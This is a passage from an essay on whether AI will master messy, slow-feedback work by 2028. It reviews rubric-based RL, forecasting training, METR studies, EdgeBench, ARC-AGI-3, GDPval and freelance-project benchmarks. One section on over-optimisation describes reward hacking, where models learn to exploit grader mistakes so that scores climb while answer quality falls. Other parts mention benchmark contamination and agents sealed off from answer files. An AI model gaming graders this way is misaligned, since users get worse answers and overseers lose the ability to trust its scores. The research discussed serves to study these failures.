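Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

If the 16 scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, an answer that scores 65% gets +1.5 and the 45% answer gets −0.5. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. But if most of the other answers scored below 45%, training would make the answer with the wrong dose more likely.

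Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the grader read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked best. They compared it with simpler methods on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A plain model grader, with no rubric | 23.9% |
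| A plain grader that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beats the plain grader by 12 points, but giving the plain grader a reference answer provides nearly eight of those points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a good answer to compare against. Medicine has plenty of reference answers, but nobody can write one for the clinic company's choice of market.

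HealthBench also favours rubric training, because it grades answers with rubrics. GPQA Diamond is a fairer test, because its multiple-choice questions have known answers. Rubric training on science questions beat training with a plain grader there too, but by at most 7% in relative terms.

### When is grading easier than doing?

Training with a model as grader can work if the grader recognises good answers more reliably than the model being trained produces them. This is clearly true of a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve but a minute to check, because the solver has to search through many possibilities and the checker looks at only one.

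In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of short stories. They had a small model write several stories from one prompt, compare them in pairs, and choose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, even when the small model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was greater for a larger model.

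The grader doesn't have to be very good. Suppose the quality of a model's stories follows a bell curve. The best of eight stories is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the grader's scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality, the story it scores highest is still on average 0.43 standard deviations above the mean (0.3 × 1.42). RL can move the model towards such stories, and the process can then be repeated.

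Grading an answer is no easier than producing it when the grader is missing the same knowledge the model is missing. A grader that doesn't know the safe dose of a drug can't tell whether an answer recommends it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information.

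Good judges sometimes disagree about what is better. Motwani and colleagues cite a study in which expert judges of creative writing agreed at about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. And when quality depends on future events, a grader has to predict them. To judge the clinic company's plan, it would have to work out how hospitals and competitors will react, which is most of what makes the plan hard to write.

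### A rising score and worse answers

RL trains a model to produce answers that score highly, and some answers score highly because the grader is wrong. Early in training, the easiest way to raise the score is usually to write better answers. Later, it may be easier to exploit the grader's mistakes. The score then keeps rising while the quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

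Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the trained model's answers to a separate set of difficult HealthBench questions. At first, the scores from both graders rose. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger grader fell further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

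The stronger grader can also be wrong, but if it were merely stricter, its scores would have started lower and still risen with the other grader's. Yang and colleagues didn't use it for training because it costs 20 times as much as the other grader.

A better grader helps a lot. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three of the best models available check criteria that, according to the training grader, a model had just learned to satisfy. With a weak grader, the share that all three judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. Training a larger model didn't help, since the rate rose by about 25 percentage points whether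 the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network).

Even a perfect grader can't make up for a bad rubric. When the three top models judged by the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong grader over the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

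About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is easy, but an answer can go wrong in too many ways to list. A rubric for business strategy would probably have the same problem, because a memo can cover competitors, costs, risks and a timetable and still recommend the wrong market.

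Researchers are working on fixes. Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on satisfying any one of them. On science questions, this raised the stronger grader's scores late in training from about 50% to 57%, but they still fell by more than 16 points from their peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to fix faulty rubrics before training starts.

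Motwani and colleagues got further with a grader that gains new criteria during training. The grader, a frozen copy of the model being trained, compares answers in pairs. It starts with one criterion and gets another every 100 steps, before the model has had much time to exploit the old ones. The newest criterion counts for half of the score. A model trained with a fixed rubric stopped improving within a few hundred steps, while theirs was still improving after 1,000. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also raised the model's HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric.

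These experiments all used small models, and the leading companies can afford better graders and rubrics. Still, the results suggest that rubrics can produce real improvement on tasks where an expert reader can recognise a good answer. Those tasks include a lot of office work, such as summaries, legal drafts and medical advice, but not decisions that seem good to an expert at the time and fail a year later.

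### Dividing a long task into steps

A grader that checks each step gives a model much more to learn from than one pass-or-fail result at the end. Suppose a project has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the whole project in about 1.2% of attempts (0.8²⁰), so a pass-or-fail result provides about 0.09 bits of information on average. Checking every step separately provides about 14 bits (20 × 0.72), or 160 times as much.

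Chen and colleagues reviewed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found researchers moving towards this kind of step-by-step scoring in both training and testing. Paying people to label the steps is expensive, and using models instead brings back all the problems with model graders.

Motwani and colleagues propose extending their method to long research projects in stages. At first, the model would only collect sources, and a grader would compare the collections. Once the model had improved at that, it would also summarise the sources, and eventually write the full report. They haven't tested this yet.

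Good steps don't always produce a good result. The clinic company could interview 20 customers, estimate its costs accurately and draw up a sensible price list, all for a product that hospitals don't need. Chen and colleagues also warn that researchers may train and test a model using the same assumptions about what counts as progress, in which case the test won't reveal errors in those assumptions.

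### Practice workplaces

Developers can also build a simulated workplace, with files, software and perhaps other models playing colleagues and clients. The AI can then attempt a project many times, as it can with the bug in the shop's website. But someone has to decide how the simulated clients behave. If simulated hospitals buy software by rules the developer made up, the AI will learn those rules, whether or not real hospitals follow them.

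*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, shows how much work such environments take and how much AI agents can learn in them. It has 134 tasks in six families:

- 39 in science and machine learning
- 36 in software engineering
- 19 in optimisation, such as finding better solutions to scheduling problems
- 19 in professional work, including finance, education, healthcare and law
- 13 in formal mathematics
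- 8 games and simulators

The tasks take human experts 57 hours on average, by ByteDance's estimate, and up to 320.

An agent has at least 12 hours for each task and gets feedback in two ways. It can run its own tests in its workspace any number of times, and it can submit its work to a separate judge, which applies hidden tests or criteria and returns a score or comments. ByteDance keeps the judge's files in a different container, a sealed-off software environment, so that the agent can't read the answers. In the professional tasks, several rounds of comments imitate a client's reviews.

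Agents improved steadily with more time, but the gains shrank. The average score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, rose from 39.0 out of 100 after two hours to 45.7 after four, and reached 51.3 after 12. The last two hours added only 0.4 points. The averages closely fit the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the highest score the agent approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β is the steepness.

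More time also gives an agent more chances to get lucky, so ByteDance compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in the continuous run, where it could build on its earlier experience, and 36.1 in the separate runs. The agent was therefore learning from the feedback as well as making more attempts.

Newer models learn faster. On 18 tasks where models started at about the same level, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, improved eight times as much in the first two hours as a model from September 2025. ByteDance estimates that this learning speed doubles roughly every three months. Faster learning supports the case for 2028, because an agent that learns more from each piece of feedback needs fewer rounds of it. Opus 4.8 also did nearly as well on professional work (47.0) as on science (48.5), although the two task families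 use different scoring methods.

But ByteDance built these tasks to supply feedback and chose work that an agent could improve bit by bit. In one task, an agent reconstructed the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours, far more drafts than a client would read, and only 27 of those submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. EdgeBench also counts an agent's best result so far, so a failed experiment only wastes time, whereas a failed product can bankrupt a company. Critics can accept that EdgeBench shows agents learning quickly from plentiful feedback, but it is much weaker evidence that agents can learn from four results that arrive six months apart.

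### Forecasting events that have already happened

Some tasks with delayed feedback can be scored without a long wait by using past events. Language models are well suited to this because their training data ends at a fixed date. A model whose data ends before last year's election, for example, can forecast the result and be scored at once.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used this trick because waiting for events would have made training too slow. They had a model turn about 248,000 news articles, published between June 2023 and April 2025, into 745,000 draft questions with short answers, usually a name or a place. Removing questions that were unclear, too easy to guess from the wording or otherwise unsuitable left about 52,000. They then trained small models with RL to give an answer and a probability q that it was right.

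Part of the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A model that is 70% sure gets 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is p, its expected score is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

which is highest when q = p. Over many questions, the model therefore does best by reporting its honest confidence, even though each event happens only once.

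Chandak and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on events from May to August 2025, and it matched much larger commercial models. It also became better calibrated on unrelated tests, meaning its stated confidence was closer to how often it was right. This is some evidence that what a model learns from forecasting transfers to other tasks, though running a company is very different from forecasting.

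The main danger is leakage, which happens when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. A news site may update an old article, or the question may reveal the answer. The model then learns to spot clues instead of forecasting. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly copies of news sites and gave the model only articles from at least a month before the outcome. They also removed hints from the questions. When they left the hints in, training made the model worse at forecasting.

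Leaks are hard to eliminate. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), eight of the 1,024 news summaries contained the betting market's estimate or a figure close to it. That is too few to explain the study's main result.

An archive can also provide several training examples from one event. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model research each question and forecast the outcome at several earlier dates, using only the news available at the time. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training lowered the model's Brier score, a measure of error in its probabilities, from 0.731 to 0.626 on events from March to May 2026. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771, which is barely worse than the original model but clearly worse than the trained one. The trained model still picked the right outcome only about half the time.

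In 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament in which people also compete. Luck plays a part in any one tournament, and the win doesn't show how much practice on old questions helped the AI. But feedback in forecasting is slow and noisy, so the win is a counterexample to the idea that AI can't become good at tasks with such feedback by 2028.

### Which other slow tasks have an archive?

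Forecasting has unusually good records. There are thousands of past cases, news from the time shows what people knew, and the outcome is usually clear. The forecast also doesn't change the outcome, so a model's forecast can be scored accurately even when it differs from the one people made. Few other slow tasks meet all these conditions.

| Slow task | What an archive could contain | What would be missing |
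|---|---|---|
| Predicting court rulings | Case documents and decisions | Little, apart from sealed evidence |
| Predicting the results of drug trials | Trial plans and published results | Results that nobody published |
| Approving loans | Applications and repayments | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
| Hiring | Applications and later performance reviews | How rejected applicants would have done |
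| Choosing a market for a product | Plans, sales and accounts | What the other market would have earned |
| Managing a team | Messages, staff turnover and results | Private conversations, and the effect of each decision |

The first two tasks are forecasts, so developers could train models on them in much the same way. The other four require choices, and old records don't show what would have happened after a different choice.

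A good forecasting model could fill part of this gap by acting as a grader. The clinic company could use it to estimate, within minutes, how likely each product is to reach $10 million in sales within two years. A developer could also use those probabilities as rewards to train a model that writes business plans. But RL would favour plans that the forecasting model overrates, and the developer might not find out until the sales figures came in two years later.

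## Does success on clean benchmarks carry over to messy tasks?

Testing models on messy tasks gives more direct evidence than arguing about how to train models. AI does worse on messy tasks than on clean ones, which have clear instructions and an automatic check, but it seems to be improving at both. To work out what this means for 2028, we need to separate how well AI does a type of task now from how fast it is improving.

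### A delay or a widening gap?

Suppose that in December 2026 the best model has a time horizon of four hours on clean tasks and one hour on messy ones, and that the clean-task horizon doubles every four months. The messy-task horizon might also double every four months, or it might double only every eight.

| | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 4 hours | 32 hours | 256 hours |
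| Messy tasks, doubling every four months | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Messy tasks, doubling every eight months | 1 hour | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |

If AI improves at the same rate on messy tasks as on clean ones, its performance on messy tasks stays eight months behind. If it improves on messy tasks at the slower rate, the lag grows from eight months in December 2026 to 20 months in December 2028.

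When the rates are equal, the delay is

delay = d × log₂(g)

where d is the doubling time and g is how many times longer the horizon is on clean tasks. On the four-month trend, the 80% horizon reaches a working month in April 2028, which leaves eight months, or two doublings, before the deadline. The horizon on messy tasks could therefore be a quarter as long and still reach a working month in time. If it were a tenth as long, it would get there in about May 2029.

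Over a long period, a slower growth rate delays the forecast much more than a lower starting horizon does. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of METR's paper on time horizons, starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, AI would reach a horizon of one month of work 4.8 years after o1. Halving the starting horizon adds only 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years.

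### METR's messiness score

Kwa and colleagues also looked for slower progress on messy tasks. Two contractors and a researcher rated METR's longer tasks on 16 properties, and each task got a point for every property it had. Some properties concern feedback. For example, a task got a point if the agent had no ready way to check its answer, if part of the scoring was hidden, or if it was hard to tell which effects the agent caused. Others concern the setting, such as whether the agent can't easily start again, an early mistake does permanent damage, the environment changes by itself, or an opponent exploits weak play.

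By these definitions, the bug in the shop's website would score one or two points, and the clinic company's choice of market would score at least 10. METR's tasks are closer to the bug, with an average of 3.2 points and none above eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8%, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length didn't explain. If the effect stayed linear, the success rate on a research paper with a messiness score of nine would be about 47% lower than on an average METR task, and with a score of 15 it would be 96% lower. No task in the set was that messy, though, so these figures are guesses. The raters' list of messy properties probably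 also exaggerates the effect, because METR picked properties that it expected to give current models trouble.

The rate of improvement looks much better for the 2028 case. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner group. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was much slower or had plateaued.

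This is the most direct evidence that AI's progress on messy tasks is only delayed, but it covers a narrow range of messiness. None of METR's tasks involved other autonomous agents, few penalized a single mistake, and the environment rarely changed unless the agent did something. A program scored the tasks, and those used in the comparison took less than an hour. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so fast progress on such short tasks may be weak evidence of progress on messy projects that last weeks.

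Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are so unrealistic that even the figures for 80% success risk being overinterpreted, citing METR's own list of ways they differ from real work. This is a good reason to expect AI to do worse on real tasks, but a weaker reason to expect it to improve more slowly on them, since the kinds of messiness that METR could vary lowered scores but didn't slow the improvement. We don't know whether the same is true of the kinds that METR's tasks didn't include.

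Kwa and colleagues report that every model they tested often had difficulty telling whether its solution was right when it had no feedback from a unit test or a checking script. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function, and each query used up a limited resource.

It can be hard to predict which kinds of messiness will make a task harder for AI. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of reports, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the hint about which report to read. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had searched for the report name given in the question, found nothing because the real name was slightly different, and guessed. With no name to search for, it looked more widely.

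### Work that depends on context

The messiness score leaves out most of what an employee learns on the job. To study this, Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's code repositories. The repository's maintainers solved them 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors.

One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 made about 30 attempts, and every one failed. The models knew the tools better than the contractors, who had to look some of them up, but the models struggled with the larger context of the code base.

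The models did roughly as well on these issues as METR would expect from the contractors' times, and much worse than it would expect from the maintainers' times. The models are old and there were only a handful of issues, but the results suggest that a level gap of five to 18 times is realistic for work that depends heavily on context. At a doubling every four months, that gap is a delay of nine to 17 months. AI would then be unable to do a month of such work until after the deadline, even if it improved at that work as fast as at everything else.

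### Other subjects

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers domains beyond METR's own software tasks. METR describes the trends in these domains as similarly exponential, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Differences that large matter even if horizons double at the same rate in every field. A field whose horizon is 100 times shorter than software's is 6.6 doublings behind. If AI reaches a month of software work in April 2028, it would not reach a month of work in that field until about July 2030.

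An older comparison by Epoch AI shows how uneven AI performance can be across tasks. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. But AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Giving such a system a single time horizon would be misleading.

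METR's comparison doesn't show that messy work follows the trend, because it relies largely on existing benchmarks with answer keys, such as science questions and maths contests. These benchmarks cover more subjects than METR's own tasks, but they aren't much messier. METR's November 2026 update came closer to messy work, and models did worse on its tasks that required judgement.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

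Another way to compare clean and messy standards is to have a program and a person each grade the same work. Software suits this because open-source projects have both automatic tests and maintainers who decide which changes to accept.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests the original programmers had written for these issues, and METR excluded runs in which it found the original solution online.

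Its code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way. METR then had people review 15 of the solutions, one per task, and none was ready to use.

| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
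| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Solutions that passed the tests had nearly as many of the other problems as solutions that failed, so passing was weak evidence that the rest of the work was good. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. An agent that leaves this much work is useful but does not yet replace the programmer.

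Four passing solutions are too few to prove much, and METR's staff reviewed them rather than the projects' maintainers. A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), fixed both problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. A program then checks whether the model's change fixes the issue without breaking anything else.

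METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the issues. Five models wrote these solutions, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate became an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their automatic grader scores.

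Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Others were more serious, because the change passed the tests but broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

A rough calculation turns this into a delay. If a model passes the tests half the time on some set of tasks, and maintainers reject half of those passing solutions, its success rate drops from 50% to 25%, and its odds of success fall from 1:1 to 1:3. On METR's curve, with the steepness calculated earlier for Mythos Preview (k = 0.85), this is equivalent to shortening the model's time horizon by a factor of 3^(1/0.85), or about 3.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is a delay of seven and a half months, which would move the arrival of month-long tasks from April 2028 to around December, right at the deadline.

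The evidence for slower improvement is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores (standard error 5.5). When METR looked only at models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In one of the three projects, acceptance by maintainers rose faster than the automatic scores.

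The kinds of mistakes also changed. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, overall acceptance hardly improved, but many solutions that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mainly improved code quality. This looks like ordinary progress on a more subjective standard, lagging behind progress on the tests.

METR doesn't treat the rejections as proof of a basic limitation. The agents had one attempt and no reviewer comments, while a human programmer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions could probably prevent many of the style complaints. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and no comparable review covers the models of 2026. Documentation problems are also a mild form of messiness, since a maintainer can spot them within minutes and explain how to fix them.

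### When correct work fails the test

Automatic graders can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI argued in an audit that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures progress among the best models. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), the reasons are badly designed tests and contamination, meaning that models had already seen some of the material in training.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the coding benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed problems at 5–10%.

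OpenAI found similar flaws in SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Programmers wrote many of the tests to check one specific change, after long discussions that aren't included in the model's input. A test might require the original programmer's exact error message and reject a correct repair that words it differently.

METR's study of maintainers had found little of this. Its maintainers reviewed some solutions that had failed the tests, from 27 issues, and found valid work for only one issue. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's result. With so few issues, the true share could still be as high as 19%, and OpenAI looked among problems that good models kept failing, where flawed tests were most likely.

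Scores on these benchmarks can therefore be too low or too high. If 16% of the problems reject correct work, a model that solved every problem in its own way would score at most 84%. A model could score higher by remembering the expected answers. Chen and colleagues cite work that traces a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench to weak tests or leaked answers.

These flaws make it harder to measure how fast models are improving, as well as how capable they are. Near the top of a flawed benchmark, a better model can score no higher, while a model that has seen more of the answers can seem to have improved. Overly strict tests reject correct solutions to some problems, while maintainers found faults in about half of the solutions that passed, and these two errors don't cancel out for a customer. When developers use such tests for RL, training also pushes the model away from correct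 solutions that the tests reject.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests a different part of messy work, figuring out what to do when nobody explains the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests how efficiently AI learns new skills, released it in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but gets no instructions, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

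Each game has at least six levels. The first introduces the rules and is easy enough that a player sometimes finishes it by luck. To make sure that later levels require understanding, the foundation had random players make up to a million moves and required that they never finish one of these levels. An agent that learned only from wins would have nothing to learn from on those levels.

People can solve all the games, most in a few minutes. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people, so trying every possibility earns little. In March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, according to later results from the foundation. Its September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives GPT-6 Astra two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

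The two scores differ because the foundation ran the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long records of past moves.

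The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing models, but a forecast of what AI can do should take the higher score seriously, since customers can also use the better software. Harnesses have made a large difference before. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that one raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, from 31% to 54%, although the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

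Within six months, AI went from almost complete failure to learning unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people. This is a serious problem for the view that AI needs clear goals and thousands of practice attempts for every new task. However, the comparison counts only moves, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

The games also lack most of what makes the clinic company's decision hard. Nothing on the grid changes until the player moves, so effects are easy to trace, and the player can undo a mistake. The player learns at once when a level is complete, and the next level starts minutes later. The clinic company can't undo a year spent on hospitals, and its rivals keep acting while it decides. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence about whether an AI can work out an unstated goal, but almost no evidence about whether it can handle noisy or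 delayed feedback.

We also don't know how AI improved so quickly. A company could generate thousands of similar games, each with an automatic score, and use them for RL. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier tests, on purpose or by accident. When it gave Gemini 3 a puzzle in which numbers stood for colours, the model used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt didn't explain the code or name the test. The foundation keeps ARC-AGI-3's scoring games private and designed them to differ from existing games. That makes memorising answers unlikely, but it doesn't rule out practice on similar games.

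### Has AI improved at writing and law?

Work whose quality only a person can judge is a better test of transfer. Todd's article for 80,000 Hours gives examples from several fields. OpenAI's o1 got better at legal reasoning even though OpenAI didn't seem to have trained it on law. In a March 2026 comparison by The New York Times, most people preferred AI-written passages to ones by famous authors, including Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. The head of a large hedge fund said in January 2026 that AI's work was insightful for a few sentences and then "all garbage". By May, he said agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with advanced degrees in finance weeks or months.

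These examples make it hard to claim that AI is stuck on messy or subjective work. They are weaker evidence that RL on maths and code caused the improvement.

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 on law comes closest to a before-and-after test that would settle the question of transfer, because OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to GPT-4o. But outsiders don't know what problems OpenAI used, and a few thousand legal questions among them could explain the gain. o1 also thinks for much longer before it answers. It may have learned to check each step and consider exceptions, using legal knowledge that GPT-4o already had. That would still be useful transfer, since careful reasoning helps in many jobs. It would help less where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, such as how a particular hospital decides what to buy.

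Preference tests like the one in The New York Times measure something that no program can score, and it is impressive that AI did well against great novelists. But companies have trained models on people's preferences since the early chatbots, and can now add model graders, which have improved stories in experiments. We would expect that direct training to produce good writing even if maths and code contributed nothing. Whether a passage is enjoyable is subjective, but feedback on it is fast and cheap to collect because a reader can choose between two passages in minutes. Feedback on other goals is much slower to arrive, and a publisher who wants to know whether a novel will still have readers in 20 years has to wait.

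A larger pretraining run could also explain progress in both fields, since the internet contains plenty of fiction and legal argument. The clearest way to separate these causes would be to train two copies of one pretrained model, the first with RL only on maths and code and the second with RL on legal work as well. Both would get the same thinking time on new legal cases, and experienced lawyers could grade the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. The companies have the means to run this test, and a large gain for the first copy would be strong evidence for transfer.

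Chollet and colleagues think that direct training explains most of what AI can do. In their view, reasoning models can reliably automate a task only if their pretraining data covers the subject and the task provides feedback that a program can verify. They see this as a basic difference from people, whose reasoning depends less on what they already know. If they are right, abilities would spread from field to field as companies pay for the data and the graders. Epoch AI found faster progress in maths and code, but not on a test with a set-up that companies hadn't focused on, which fits this view. But AI's success in writing suggests that the verification condition is too strict, since a human or a model can sometimes judge the work instead.

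Whether skills transfer between fields matters for 2028 because AGI has to do almost all cognitive tasks. If they do, progress in maths and code will improve AI in fields that no company has trained it for. If they don't, each field needs its own examples and judges. AI companies have enough money to provide these for law, finance and other large professions within two years, but they have less reason to do so for the thousands of smaller ones.

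## How do AI systems do in real jobs?

An employer needs to know whether an AI's work is good enough to use, not whether the AI acquired the skill through transfer or direct training. Researchers have tested this by comparing AI's work with samples from experts, giving AI whole projects that freelancers had already completed, and measuring what companies produce once their staff use AI. AI looks less impressive as the work gets closer to a real job, but missing feedback explains only part of this.

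### Work samples from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including editors, compliance officers and real-estate brokers. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay where at least 60% of the work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the finished product the expert made. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

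For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the AI's work against the human's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties, so at 50% the judges still prefer the human's work half the time. The judges agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Random disagreement tends to pull scores towards the middle, which makes weak models look somewhat better than they are and strong ones somewhat worse.

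The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. In updated results, the top model reached about 74%.

The models got no feedback from a client, but each request contained everything they needed to know. In a real job, finding out what a client wants can be a large part of the work. The models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

The models could still check their own work, but often didn't. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until the researchers told it to inspect its files, for example by converting them to images and looking at them. It then inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The squares disappeared, and its score rose by five percentage points. So AI could get some of the feedback it fails to use at work easily and immediately.

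Progress in maths doesn't guarantee progress on these tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. It may have done worse because it stopped sooner, after 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45. On a separate test with multi-week projects and thousands of source files, Astra scored about 90 points above Sol, which implies a win rate of about 63%. Its analysis was better than Sol's on that test, but its presentation was worse.

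### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 complete projects instead. Most came from freelancers on the job site Upwork, who sold the researchers each project's instructions, input files and finished work. The projects include architectural plans, 3D models, animated videos, sound effects and data charts. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours, which raises the average to 29 hours.

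Three evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's product as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues also tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that a product could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025, the best AI agent successfully completed 2.5% of freelance projects. By July 2026, the best score had risen to 16.1% (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes that score to Anthropic's Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

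The scores from these two dates allow very different forecasts. If the best score keeps rising by 1.5 percentage points a month, it reaches about 60% by the end of 2028. If the odds of success instead keep growing by the same percentage each month, the score follows an S-shaped curve, passing 50% in early 2027 and 90% around the end of that year. The launch score represents only about six successful projects, so the true growth rate could be quite different from the rate in either forecast.

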